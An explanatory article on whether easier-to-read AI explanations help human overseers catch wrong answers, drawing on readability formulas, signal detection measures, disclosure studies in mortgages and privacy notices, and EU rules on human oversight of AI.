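# Does making AI explanations easier to read help human overseers catch errors?

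## What is a readable explanation, and what counts as catching an error?

When a language model answers a question, it usually also writes an explanation, such as a few lines of reasoning or the evidence for a diagnosis. An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject the answer, and who often has to rely mostly on the explanation. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, note that laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and that it is real oversight only if it reliably lowers the risk.

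Making explanations easier to read could help or hinder overseers in catching errors. Plain wording saves time and should make mistakes easier to notice. But readers may also question clear prose less and so accept more of what they read, including wrong answers.

A small case shows what the job involves. A tank holds 480 litres of water, and a pump takes out 15 litres a minute for 20 minutes. How much water is left? An AI system answers 180 litres and explains:

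> The pump removes 15 litres each minute, so in 20 minutes it removes 300 litres. Taking 300 from 480 leaves 180 litres in the tank.

The overseer can accept this answer or flag it as wrong, and here accepting is right. The sum is easy enough that the overseer could also skip the explanation and do the arithmetic alone. This matters because several of the best experiments on explanations use school mathematics.

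### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Readability is how easily a given reader can take in a text. It comes from wording and layout, and it varies with the reader, since a page that a nurse skims may stop an accountant at the first line. It has nothing to do with truth. Here is another explanation for the tank problem:

> The pump runs for a while and takes out some of the water. That leaves 280 litres in the tank.

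This explanation is easy to read but useless for checking the answer. The answer it gives, 280, is wrong, but the text would read just as well with the correct answer, 180. Neither version contains a step that an overseer could check against the question, so an overseer can catch the error only by doing the sum unaided.

This text lacks checkability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. An explanation can also be checkable without being very readable in the ordinary sense. For example, the line 480 − (15 × 20) = 180 contains no sentence, but anyone who knows the notation can verify it in seconds.

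*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) calls a solution "legible" if it is clear and easy to check, and defines checkability formally. A model called the prover writes solutions, and a verifier judges them. Completeness means that a helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from an adversarial prover of the same class. No person or model is perfect at this, so in practice the paper settles for approximations to both.

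When people praise an explanation as "clear", they usually leave out soundness, which is whether readers reject wrong answers. A writing style that makes every correct answer easy to accept still fails if readers also accept wrong answers written that way. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the term "error verifiability" for much the same idea. They define a good justification as one that exposes the error when the answer is wrong and confirms the answer when it is right.

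An explanation is persuasive if it makes the overseer more likely to accept its answer. Researchers who study how to interpret language models often call this plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct. Persuasiveness does some good when the answer is right, because the overseer is less likely to flag it needlessly, but it does harm when the answer is wrong. The overseer does not know in advance whether the answer is right.

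Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If engineers attach a second component to a model and train that component on explanations written by people, it will learn to produce text that sounds like a person giving reasons. The training does not require the text to reflect how the model reached its decision.

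Even a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, may not show how the model reached that answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a trace can be a valid path to the solution without being the computation the model performed, and that it can omit factors that affected the answer. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they rely on proxies to check whether a trace matches it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

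In the water tank example, an overseer needn't care much about faithfulness, because the steps are right or wrong whatever went on inside the model. Kirchner and colleagues also separate explainability, which tries to give an account of the model's reasoning, from legibility, which lets a reader verify the solution, and it is possible to have either without the other.

Faithfulness matters far more when the overseer has nothing to check the answer against. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an interpretation of that prediction. The judge cannot work out the correct answer independently and takes the interpretation to be the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case here.

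### What readability formulas measure

Of the four properties, readability is the only one with a cheap and popular measuring stick. A readability formula estimates reading difficulty from surface features of a text, and two such formulas dominate. Both use the average number of words in a sentence and the average number of syllables in a word:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

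Grade Level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Easier text gets a higher Reading Ease score and a lower Grade Level, which estimates the US school year at which a reader can understand the text.

Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, published the Reading Ease formula in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). He later explained his reasoning in *How to Write Plain English*. He thought longer sentences take more mental work because readers must hold the ideas in suspense until the punctuation allows a pause, and that words with many prefixes and suffixes add to the load. The scale runs from 0 to 100, with 60 as the minimum for plain English, though scores can fall outside the range at either end. Flesch gave the Internal Revenue Code minus 6. The score doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. "John loves Mary" gets 92, and a long-winded version,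 in which John allegedly has a profound affection for Mary as compared to several other people, gets 32.

The Grade Level formula comes from the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for the sailors who used them. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools. Each person took a standard reading test, then filled in the gaps in passages from the manuals with every fifth word removed. The researchers assigned a passage to a grade level when half the readers at that level filled in at least 35% of the gaps correctly. They then used regression on the 18 passages to find the weights for sentence length and word length that best predicted those levels.

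The formula estimates whether people can follow a text. The Navy had good reason to want that, since an earlier Air Force study had traced costly errors to instructions that were hard to read. But the sailors were reading official manuals, and nobody asked them to decide whether to believe what they read, as an overseer must with an AI's explanation.

The first sentence of the explanation of the tank problem has 15 words and 21 syllables, and the second has 10 words and 12 syllables. (Flesch's rules count any figure, such as 480, as a word of one syllable.) Together they have 25 words and 33 syllables, or 12.5 words per sentence and 1.32 syllables per word.

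Reading Ease = 206.835 − (1.015 × 12.5) − (84.6 × 1.32) = 206.835 − 12.69 − 111.67 ≈ 82.5

Grade Level = (0.39 × 12.5) + (11.8 × 1.32) − 15.59 = 4.88 + 15.58 − 15.59 ≈ 4.9

A text that scores 82.5 on Flesch's scale is at a sixth-grade level by his conversion table, but just below a fifth-grade level by the Navy formula. A gap of that size is normal. *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US health agency AHRQ, warns that scores for one text can differ by several grades depending on the formula.

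Now suppose the AI system gets the multiplication wrong and carries the mistake through:

> The pump removes 15 litres each minute, so in 20 minutes it removes 200 litres. Taking 200 from 480 leaves 280 litres in the tank.

The text still has 25 words, 33 syllables and 2 sentences, so its Reading Ease is still 82.5 and its Grade Level is still 4.9. Writing the numbers out as words would not change the comparison, because "two hundred" has as many syllables as "three hundred". The empty explanation, in which the pump runs for a while, scores as easier to read than both. Its 20 words and 22 syllables give it a Reading Ease of about 104, above the top of the scale, and a Grade Level of 1.3.

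The formulas do not even measure readability very well. Ginny Redish, a writing specialist quoted by CMSWire, points out that "I wave my hand" and "I waive my rights" get identical Flesch scores. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight traditional formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Grade Level formula, which researchers in the field use most, had a correlation of only 0.16 with those ratings. Most of the formulas rated one summary at college level or harder, largely because of terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome", although its writer had explained that term as "a very serious lung disease" and readers found the text fairly easy.

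Language models judge readability better than surface formulas do. The best model in that comparison reached a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, and *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) likewise found, across five datasets, that model-based measures track human judgments more closely. A claim that an explanation is "more readable" may rest on a formula score alone, and a writer can raise that score by splitting sentences without making anything clearer. Even a perfect measure of readability would not show whether an explanation is correct.

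### Detection, false alarms and discrimination

Many studies of explanations measure whether people understood the text, liked it or trusted the system. These measures are useful, but they don't count the errors people caught. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about tests of AI skills in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they argue that knowing that models make things up is different from catching a made-up claim in one's own work under time pressure.

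To count the errors an overseer catches, a researcher needs to know which answers are correct and record whether the overseer accepts or rejects each one. There are four possible outcomes: accepting a correct answer, rejecting a correct answer, accepting an incorrect answer, and rejecting an incorrect answer.

| | Overseer flags the answer | Overseer accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed (overreliance) |
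| **AI answer is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers they flag. Neither rate means much without the other, because an overseer who flags every answer has a detection rate of 100% without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, combines the two rates to separate an overseer's skill at spotting errors from their general tendency to flag answers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard account. Applied to oversight, the theory assumes that each answer makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some right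 answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer flags an answer when their suspicion passes a threshold.

Two different things can therefore change the rates. The overseer may get better at telling right from wrong, which means that the two groups overlap less. This ability is discrimination. Or the threshold may move. An overseer with a high threshold leans towards accepting answers whatever their correctness, and this leaning is acceptance bias. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations:

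d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The matching measure of bias, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. When flagging is the "yes" response, a positive c means the overseer leans towards accepting answers.

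The distinction also matters outside AI. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually they can still see as well as before, but their threshold for calling an item faulty has shifted, so trying to improve their eyesight would not address the cause.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose overseers check 1,000 of an AI system's answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The table gives invented results for three versions of the explanations, and for an overseer who accepts every answer without reading.

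| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Overall accuracy | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 69% | 40 | 270 |
| Text B | 45% | 18% | 0.79 | 78% | 55 | 162 |
| Text C | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | 70.5% | 25 | 270 |
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 90% | 100 | 0 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. With Text A, the overseers accept 630 of the 900 right answers and flag 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so 690 of their 1,000 decisions, or 69%, are correct.

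Suppose Text B is a plainer rewrite of Text A. Accuracy rises by nine points, so one could truthfully report that simpler explanations improved people's decisions, but the overseers also miss 15 more errors. d′ barely changes, which means they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They are more willing to accept answers, with c rising from 0.14 to 0.52, and this raises accuracy because most of the answers are right.

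Text B may still be the better choice for some work. It leads to 108 fewer needless flags but 15 more missed errors, so it is better unless a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless flag. That trade-off is fine for film recommendations but terrible for drug doses. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it gives both mistakes the same weight.

Text C has the effect a designer of explanations should want. Compared with Text A, overseers catch 15 more errors and raise no more false alarms, and d′ rises from 0.78 to 1.20. Accuracy rises by only 1.5 percentage points because only a tenth of the answers are wrong. The rewrite that lets more errors through raises accuracy about six times as much, so judging by accuracy alone would favor it.

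The last row poses the biggest problem for using accuracy as the measure, because accepting every answer gives higher accuracy than any of the three texts. Zhu and colleagues use the same 90% case to argue for a balanced score that gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones.

d′ is a pure measure of discrimination only if overseers' suspicion follows a normal curve, with the same spread, for both correct and incorrect answers. Researchers cannot test that assumption with accept-or-flag decisions alone, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. A difference in d′ as small as the one between 0.78 and 0.79 would be meaningless in a real experiment.

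Detection is also hard to measure when errors are rare. A participant who checks 20 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time will see about two wrong ones. With two errors, the detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers can pool data across participants, adjust the extreme values or show people more errors. In the human study by Zhu and colleagues, half of the 40 answers were wrong. This gives a steadier estimate of the detection rate, but people who see errors half the time may well be more suspicious than an overseer whose system rarely fails.

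Papers also define "hit" and "false alarm" differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice, and it calculates both rates only from cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Counting acceptances instead of flags leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. A reader who misses this difference could mistake a rise in false alarms for extra caution when it means more overreliance.

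Real experiments, like invented ones, can show a change in bias without a change in discrimination. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles asking whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some worked alone, and others had help, in one of several formats, from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the system's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their bias measure, c, was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation and uncertainty cues added. Because "yes" meant that the theme was present, this shift does not directly measure willingness to accept the AI's answer. The format had no significant effect on discrimination (d′) or overall accuracy, so an experiment that recorded only accuracy would have found no significant difference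 between the groups.

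## What did readability formulas and plain-language rules achieve in disclosures?

Since the 1970s, lawmakers and government agencies have relied on readability formulas and similar plain-language rules, although the formulas don't measure whether a sentence is true. They have applied them mainly to disclosures, which are information that a company or an official must give people before they make a decision, such as loan terms, privacy notices and the risk warnings for a share offering. A judge's instructions to a jury serve a similar purpose. The reader of a disclosure is in a position similar to an overseer's. For example, a borrower must decide whether to sign a loan agreement by relying mainly on a document from the lender, who wants the borrower to sign.

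Researchers who tested rewritten disclosures on readers mostly measured whether people understood them. Hardly any planted an error in the text and counted the readers who caught it. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether overseers could follow an explanation than of whether they would notice a wrong one.

### Rewrites that helped

Jury instructions are notoriously badly written. Randall (2019) quotes one: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Both sentences have only five words, but the abstract nouns and the double negative make them hard to understand. A juror would have no trouble with "People often forget things, and they often misremember things honestly".

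In 1979 Robert and Veda Charrow ran what The Jury Expert, a journal about trials, describes as the first psycholinguistic study of standard jury instructions. They asked people to paraphrase California's civil instructions, and the paraphrases got only about half of the content right, according to Korompai's *Illustrations and other possible contributors to clarity in jury instructions*. The Charrows looked for the grammar, vocabulary and structure that confused people, and concluded that the language hurt comprehension more than the difficulty of the law did. Comprehension improved when they simplified the language.

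Later studies mostly agree. Randall reports two in which plain-English instructions improved comprehension. In *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions*, 314 people watched videotaped instructions and then answered short questions. Those who heard simplified instructions understood more, but the complex instructions came from an actual trial and the simplified ones from a simulated trial, so wording may not have been the only difference. Korompai considers that, across the field as a whole, plain language has not significantly improved comprehension on its own. These studies also measured only comprehension, and a juror who understands the instructions can still reach the wrong verdict.

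The best numbers come from mortgage disclosures. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, a study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) first interviewed 36 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Many had loans that cost more than they believed or carried restrictions they did not know about. Lacko and Pappalardo then wrote a new three-page form, with all the key costs on the first page, and tested it with 819 recent borrowers in 12 places around the country. Half used the new form and half used the existing ones, and all of them answered questions about two invented loans.

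Borrowers with the existing forms got 61% of the questions right, and those with the prototype got 80%. The improvement was larger for complicated loans (from 56% to 78%) than for simple ones (from 66% to 82%). The table gives some of the individual results.

| Borrowers who failed to identify... | Existing forms | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| the total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
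| the loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| a large balloon payment | 30% | 30% |

The prototype changed the content of the forms as well as the wording. It included some figures that the law did not require on the existing forms, such as the total up-front charges, and left out details that Lacko and Pappalardo thought unimportant or confusing. So the biggest improvement in the table may have come more from printing the total than from describing it plainly.

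The balloon payment result is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes that clear text will expose problems. A balloon payment is a large lump sum due at the end of a loan, and a borrower who overlooks it may be unable to pay. Although the prototype highlighted it, just as many people missed it as before. This was one question in one experiment, but it shows that a dangerous oversight can remain just as common despite a large average gain.

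A few years later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency created in 2010, had to merge two overlapping sets of mortgage forms. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) describes how the bureau and its contractor tested draft forms in ten rounds of consumer interviews, revising them after each round. They then ran a controlled experiment with 858 people in 20 places. People using the new forms answered 76.2% of the 39 main questions correctly, compared with 59.3% for people using the old ones. The improvement was about the same whether or not people had bought or refinanced a home in the previous five years.

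One task in this experiment resembles an overseer's work. Lenders give an estimate when a borrower applies and a final statement before the loan closes, and the terms can change in between. The researchers deliberately changed some terms and asked people to compare the two documents. People got 54.9% of the comparison questions right with the old forms and 69.0% with the new ones, a real improvement at checking one document against another. But the score does not separate changes that people missed from changes that they imagined. Even with the new forms, people got about three in ten questions wrong, although they were in a quiet room and had been told to compare the documents.

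Both mortgage teams began with the questions a borrower needs to answer, such as which loan is cheaper or how much cash is due at closing, and arranged the page so that the answers were easy to find. The principles that Lacko and Pappalardo list for their form cover content, simple language and layout, but don't include a readability formula score.

They also tested the forms on readers and found problems that no formula would have shown. In the bureau's experiment, people did significantly worse with the new forms on one question about closing costs. The team worked out why, changed the form and tested it again before the rule became final. A small reservation is that Kleimann Communication Group helped design the forms and also led the analysis of how well they worked.

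### Easier words, same understanding

Readability formulas caught on largely because testing text on readers is slow and expensive. Duffy and U'Ren (1982) report in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* that the US Navy had about 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 pages a year, far too many to test on sailors. A formula cost almost nothing and gave a score that could be written into a contract. By 1979, two-thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer regulations had set a formula score as the standard. Testing is even harder with language models, because they write a new explanation for each answer and nobody can test each one on readers first.

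Duffy and U'Ren tested whether rewriting a text to lower its grade-level score also makes it easier to understand. They followed the usual advice for readable writing rather than just splitting sentences to lower the score. In eight passages from a standard reading test, they replaced about a quarter of the content words with more familiar ones and cut the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8. Together, the changes lowered the reading level from grade 11.5 to grade 5.5.

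Five experiments tested the passages on Navy recruits, under conditions chosen so that easier text ought to help most. The recruits did not know the topics and had little reason to try hard, and some were poor readers.

In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions, read the passage and then answered. Easier vocabulary raised the average score from 60.0% to 63.3%, but weaker readers did slightly worse with the fully simplified version than with the original. In the second experiment, 571 recruits worked under heavy time pressure, and easier vocabulary raised weaker readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. In the third, 124 recruits filled in missing words, the method researchers use to build readability formulas, and the rewriting made no significant difference. Across the five experiments, the only benefit large enough to matter in practice occurred when weaker readers had to remember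 a passage they could no longer see, and only when the vocabulary alone was simplified.

The formula scores were also a poor guide to which changes helped. Shortening sentences improved the scores far more than changing words did, but only the word changes helped, and only occasionally. Duffy and U'Ren suggest a reason. Formulas predict the difficulty of existing texts fairly well, perhaps because careful writers use simple words and also organize their material, give examples and connect their points. An editor who changes only the words and sentences improves the score without making these other improvements. Giles notes in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* that specialists in technical writing have long resisted formulas for similar reasons, especially as a guide to revision.

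The British government got a similar result with online contracts. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six experiments with 7,953 people. The team told participants that questions would follow and paid them about 10p for each right answer, so they had some reason to read.

Two of the experiments changed the text itself. In one, researchers rewrote a room-sharing website's terms with shorter words and sentences, which lowered their score on a readability formula from about grade 13 to grade 8.5. Readers of either version answered an average of 3.1 out of eight questions correctly. In the other, researchers cut a mobile phone contract from 1,440 words to 700. Comprehension did not improve significantly, but people felt more confident that they had understood the terms.

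The room-sharing rewrite may have helped people with little formal education, whose scores rose by 16.9%. That would fit the Navy's results for weaker readers. But the team looked for this effect only after seeing the main results, and it disappeared when they defined "lower education" slightly more broadly.

Changing what people saw first had more effect than changing the prose. In an experiment with an online clothes shop, people buying a T-shirt could click a link to read the terms. Putting four key terms on the checkout page, either with icons or as questions and answers, raised the average score on questions about the terms from 3.4 to about 4.6 out of eight. Most of the gain came from questions about the four terms on display.

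A summary can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Adding a table of key points to the shortened phone contract raised scores by 7.3% on the questions that the table answered but lowered them by 6.9% on the others. The table also increased people's trust in the company. An overseer who reads a summary of an AI system's reasoning could likewise trust the system more and pay less attention to what the summary omits, which might well include the error.

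Icons helped with the clothes shop and with a price comparison site, but when the team added them to a privacy policy of about 1,900 words, scores fell by 7.7%. The team suspects the policy was already too much for readers to take in and the icons gave them more to process.

### Readers in a hurry

The British participants received a small payment to keep reading, but people who come across a privacy notice usually want to get past it. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested simpler notices on people like that. Its survey asked about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, each respondent saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of a privacy notice. All six described the same policy, but they ranged from following none of the recommended practices for clear notices to following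 all of them.

The policy was deliberately awful, stating that the researchers would sell the data and pass it to insurance companies. Even the clearest version made little or no difference to what people understood, what rights they thought they had or how much they were willing to reveal. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes a conference where Chilton said, "People were very pleased with our policy," although the people who had seen the blank screen were also very pleased.

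Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that privacy notices were useless, and the two researchers knew readers might distrust a result that suited them. So they sent colleagues a draft of the paper, with its predictions, before they collected the data.

Inattention may not be the whole explanation. In an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, 1,441 people read extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies, some vague and others explicit about what the company did. People appeared to read closely, but whichever version they saw, they thought they had authorized practices they found intrusive. Strahilevitz thinks lawyers look at the language of a policy, while other people bring in what they already believe about companies.

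Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, distinguished people who had not read a disclosure from people who could not understand it. They worked with a US health insurer that was building a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot would send health data to Google Cloud, where HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, would not protect it, so customers had to sign an authorization first. The researchers simplified the insurer's authorization over several rounds of interviews. They used more common words, moved the important facts to the top and, in the last version, put a summary in a shaded box. The first revision lowered the reading level from grade 17.4 to grade 15, which is still college level.

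They asked 761 people to imagine an injured ankle and to ask the chatbot whether their insurance would cover treatment. Each person had to get through one of three versions of the authorization and then answer questions about it. The researchers then showed them the authorization again, asked them to read it carefully and repeated some of the questions.

On the first pass, only 39.2% of people realized that Google Cloud would receive their data, and the simpler versions were no better than the original. After the careful reading, 79.1% realized it. Whether HIPAA always protected the data was a harder question, and simpler wording helped only on the second reading, when 73.1% and 65.3% of people answered correctly with the two simplified versions, compared with 38.8% with the original. Across all versions, the share who said they would use the chatbot fell from 63.1% to 43.6% after people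 took in the new information.

Careful reading also created some mistakes. The share of people who wrongly believed that Google's employees could look at their data without further permission rose from 21.3% to 53.9%, although the redesigned versions stated the opposite. Some readers seem to have become more suspicious in general, which would make them notice real risks but also imagine others. In an overseer, such suspicion would raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. But it does not easily explain the HIPAA answers, because people who read the simplified versions did much better than people who read the original.

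In a second survey, of 456 people, Pearman and colleagues replaced the name HIPAA with "federal healthcare privacy laws" because many people assume that anything to do with HIPAA means their data is safe. The new wording made no difference. About half of the people who saw it guessed that it meant HIPAA, and nearly two-thirds of all respondents thought that HIPAA prohibits everyone from sharing health data without the patient's permission.

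Asking people how much of a disclosure they read is an unreliable way to judge whether it works. The Federal Trade Commission's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a workshop summary, describes a study of the risk warning in an allergy medicine advertisement. Four out of five participants said they had read at least half of the warning, but eye tracking showed that most had not. Many had assumed that the warning contained nothing new or that the risk was low.

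### Plain English for investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted a plain-English rule in 1998. Companies that offer shares to the public must write the cover page, summary and risk section of the prospectus in short sentences and everyday words. The rule also calls for the active voice and for tables or bullet points where the material is complex, and it forbids legal jargon and multiple negatives. Because these requirements apply only to the writing, a company can meet all of them without finding out whether any investor understands the prospectus.

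In 2012 the accounting researcher Kristina Rennekamp published experiments on how the readability of disclosures affects small investors. The investors read either good or bad news about a company, in a more or less readable disclosure. Those who read the more readable version valued the company higher after good news and lower after bad news than the others did. Rennekamp attributed this to processing fluency, the feeling that information is easy to take in, which made investors more willing to rely on the disclosure.

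Plain English led investors to take more notice of the news, including the bad news. That is fine when the company is honest. But the investors' added confidence came from the ease of reading, and a dishonest company can write just as clearly as an honest one. The experiments did not test whether investors could tell the two apart. The comparable danger for an overseer is acting with more conviction on an AI system's wrong answer because it is clearly written.

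### Is disclosure hopeless, or just untested?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure has deeper problems than bad writing. For it to work, lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and use it in their decision. A failure at any step makes the others useless. People also face many disclosures, and reading every privacy notice that applied to them would take a person hundreds of hours a year, according to research that Pearman and colleagues cite.

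Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not expect simpler wording to make disclosure work. They argue that a mortgage is complicated, so a simple description of it has to leave out things that may matter. The British phone contract supports their argument, since its summary table helped people learn the terms it included but left them knowing less about the others.

The usual reply is that most forms failed because nobody had tested them. Lacko and Pappalardo note that the US had required mortgage disclosures for many years with little evidence of how they affected borrowers. The old forms did badly when tested, and the tested replacements did much better. The Federal Trade Commission also warns that disclosures may not work if nobody tests them on consumers, and its summary describes user studies as more reliable than readability scores.

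This answer works for the mortgage forms but doesn't account for the health-data authorization. Pearman and colleagues tested their versions on users in several rounds, and most people still missed the main points on first reading. The mortgage experiments took place in supervised sessions where people had the form in front of them and questions to answer, and Kleimann Communication Group admits that the results may not hold in noisier places. Testing therefore seems to produce a form that people can use when they sit down with it, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint is that they rarely do. An overseer with a specific question to settle and enough time is more like the borrower in the testing room, while one who has to clear a long queue of AI answers is more like the customer trying to reach the chatbot.

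A US standard for safety symbols, an example from the FTC's workshop, points towards better tests. It requires at least 85% of people in a test to understand a symbol correctly and allows no more than 5% to misread it in a critical way. The separate limit for critical mistakes is sensible. The prototype mortgage form raised the average score by 19 points but would have failed such a limit on the balloon payment.

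Researchers have rarely measured whether clearer text helps people catch errors, but Dan Goldstein, Pablo Barrio and Jake Hofman did so in experiments with short phrases that put a number in perspective, such as a note that 250 calories is about 50 minutes of walking. In results published in 2016, they found that readers of such phrases remembered figures better and were better at noticing figures that the researchers had altered. The phrases make a text longer, but they give the reader something to check a number against. A reader who knows nothing about calories could still see that 2,500 of them looks wrong for a 50-minute walk.

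### What the law asks of AI explanations

European law on AI uses much of the same language as the older disclosure rules. Article 12 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018, requires organizations that use people's data to inform them about that use in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". When a computer makes a significant decision about someone without human involvement, Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

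The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

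The ruling goes further than a plain-language rule because it requires explanations to be faithful as well as readable. An explanation has to describe what was "actually applied", so a clear and convincing story that the firm made up afterwards would not comply. The court also wants the explanation to help people use their right to contest the decision, which requires something they can check. However, the firm owes this explanation to the customer, not to the staff who might have stopped the mistake beforehand.

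The EU AI Act of 2024 requires clear information for both the organizations that use high-risk AI systems and the people those systems affect. High-risk systems include many that companies use in hiring, education and lending. Under Article 13, developers must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the system must be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

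Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A readable explanation may help with all this, but it would not meet the requirement if overseers kept accepting wrong answers. The Act does not set a minimum detection rate or specify how to measure one.

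| Provision | Whom it serves | What it asks for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 12 | People whose data an organization uses | Clear text | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15, as read in C-203/22 | People subject to automated decisions | A clear and accurate explanation that they can use to contest the decision | May 2018 (ruling: February 2025) |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organizations that use high-risk AI | Clear instructions and output they can interpret | December 2027 or August 2028 |
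| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers, and the people whom errors could harm | Effective oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | A clear explanation | August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them as part of a package called the digital omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026. How much force it has before December 2027 is open to argument, because it covers only high-risk systems and lawmakers also postponed the rules that define those systems.

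## Does plain wording make readers understand more, or only feel that they do?

The best evidence that simpler wording improves understanding comes from a large randomized trial at Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's language model, Gemini, to simplify 31 short texts on medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. Other Gemini models scored each rewrite for readability and compared it with the original, claim by claim, to check that it kept all the information. Over 824 rounds, the system used these scores to improve the rewriting model's instructions.

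The trial had 4,563 adult participants. Each person read texts on one subject, and the team screened out anyone who had studied it. Participants saw the original texts, the simplified ones or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions about each text. Those given only the original texts got 44.3% of the questions right, and those given only the simplified texts got 48.2%. Each question had five options, so someone guessing at random would get about 20% right. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew about 30% of the answers with the original texts and 35% with the simplified ones.

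The gain was by far the largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text while answering.

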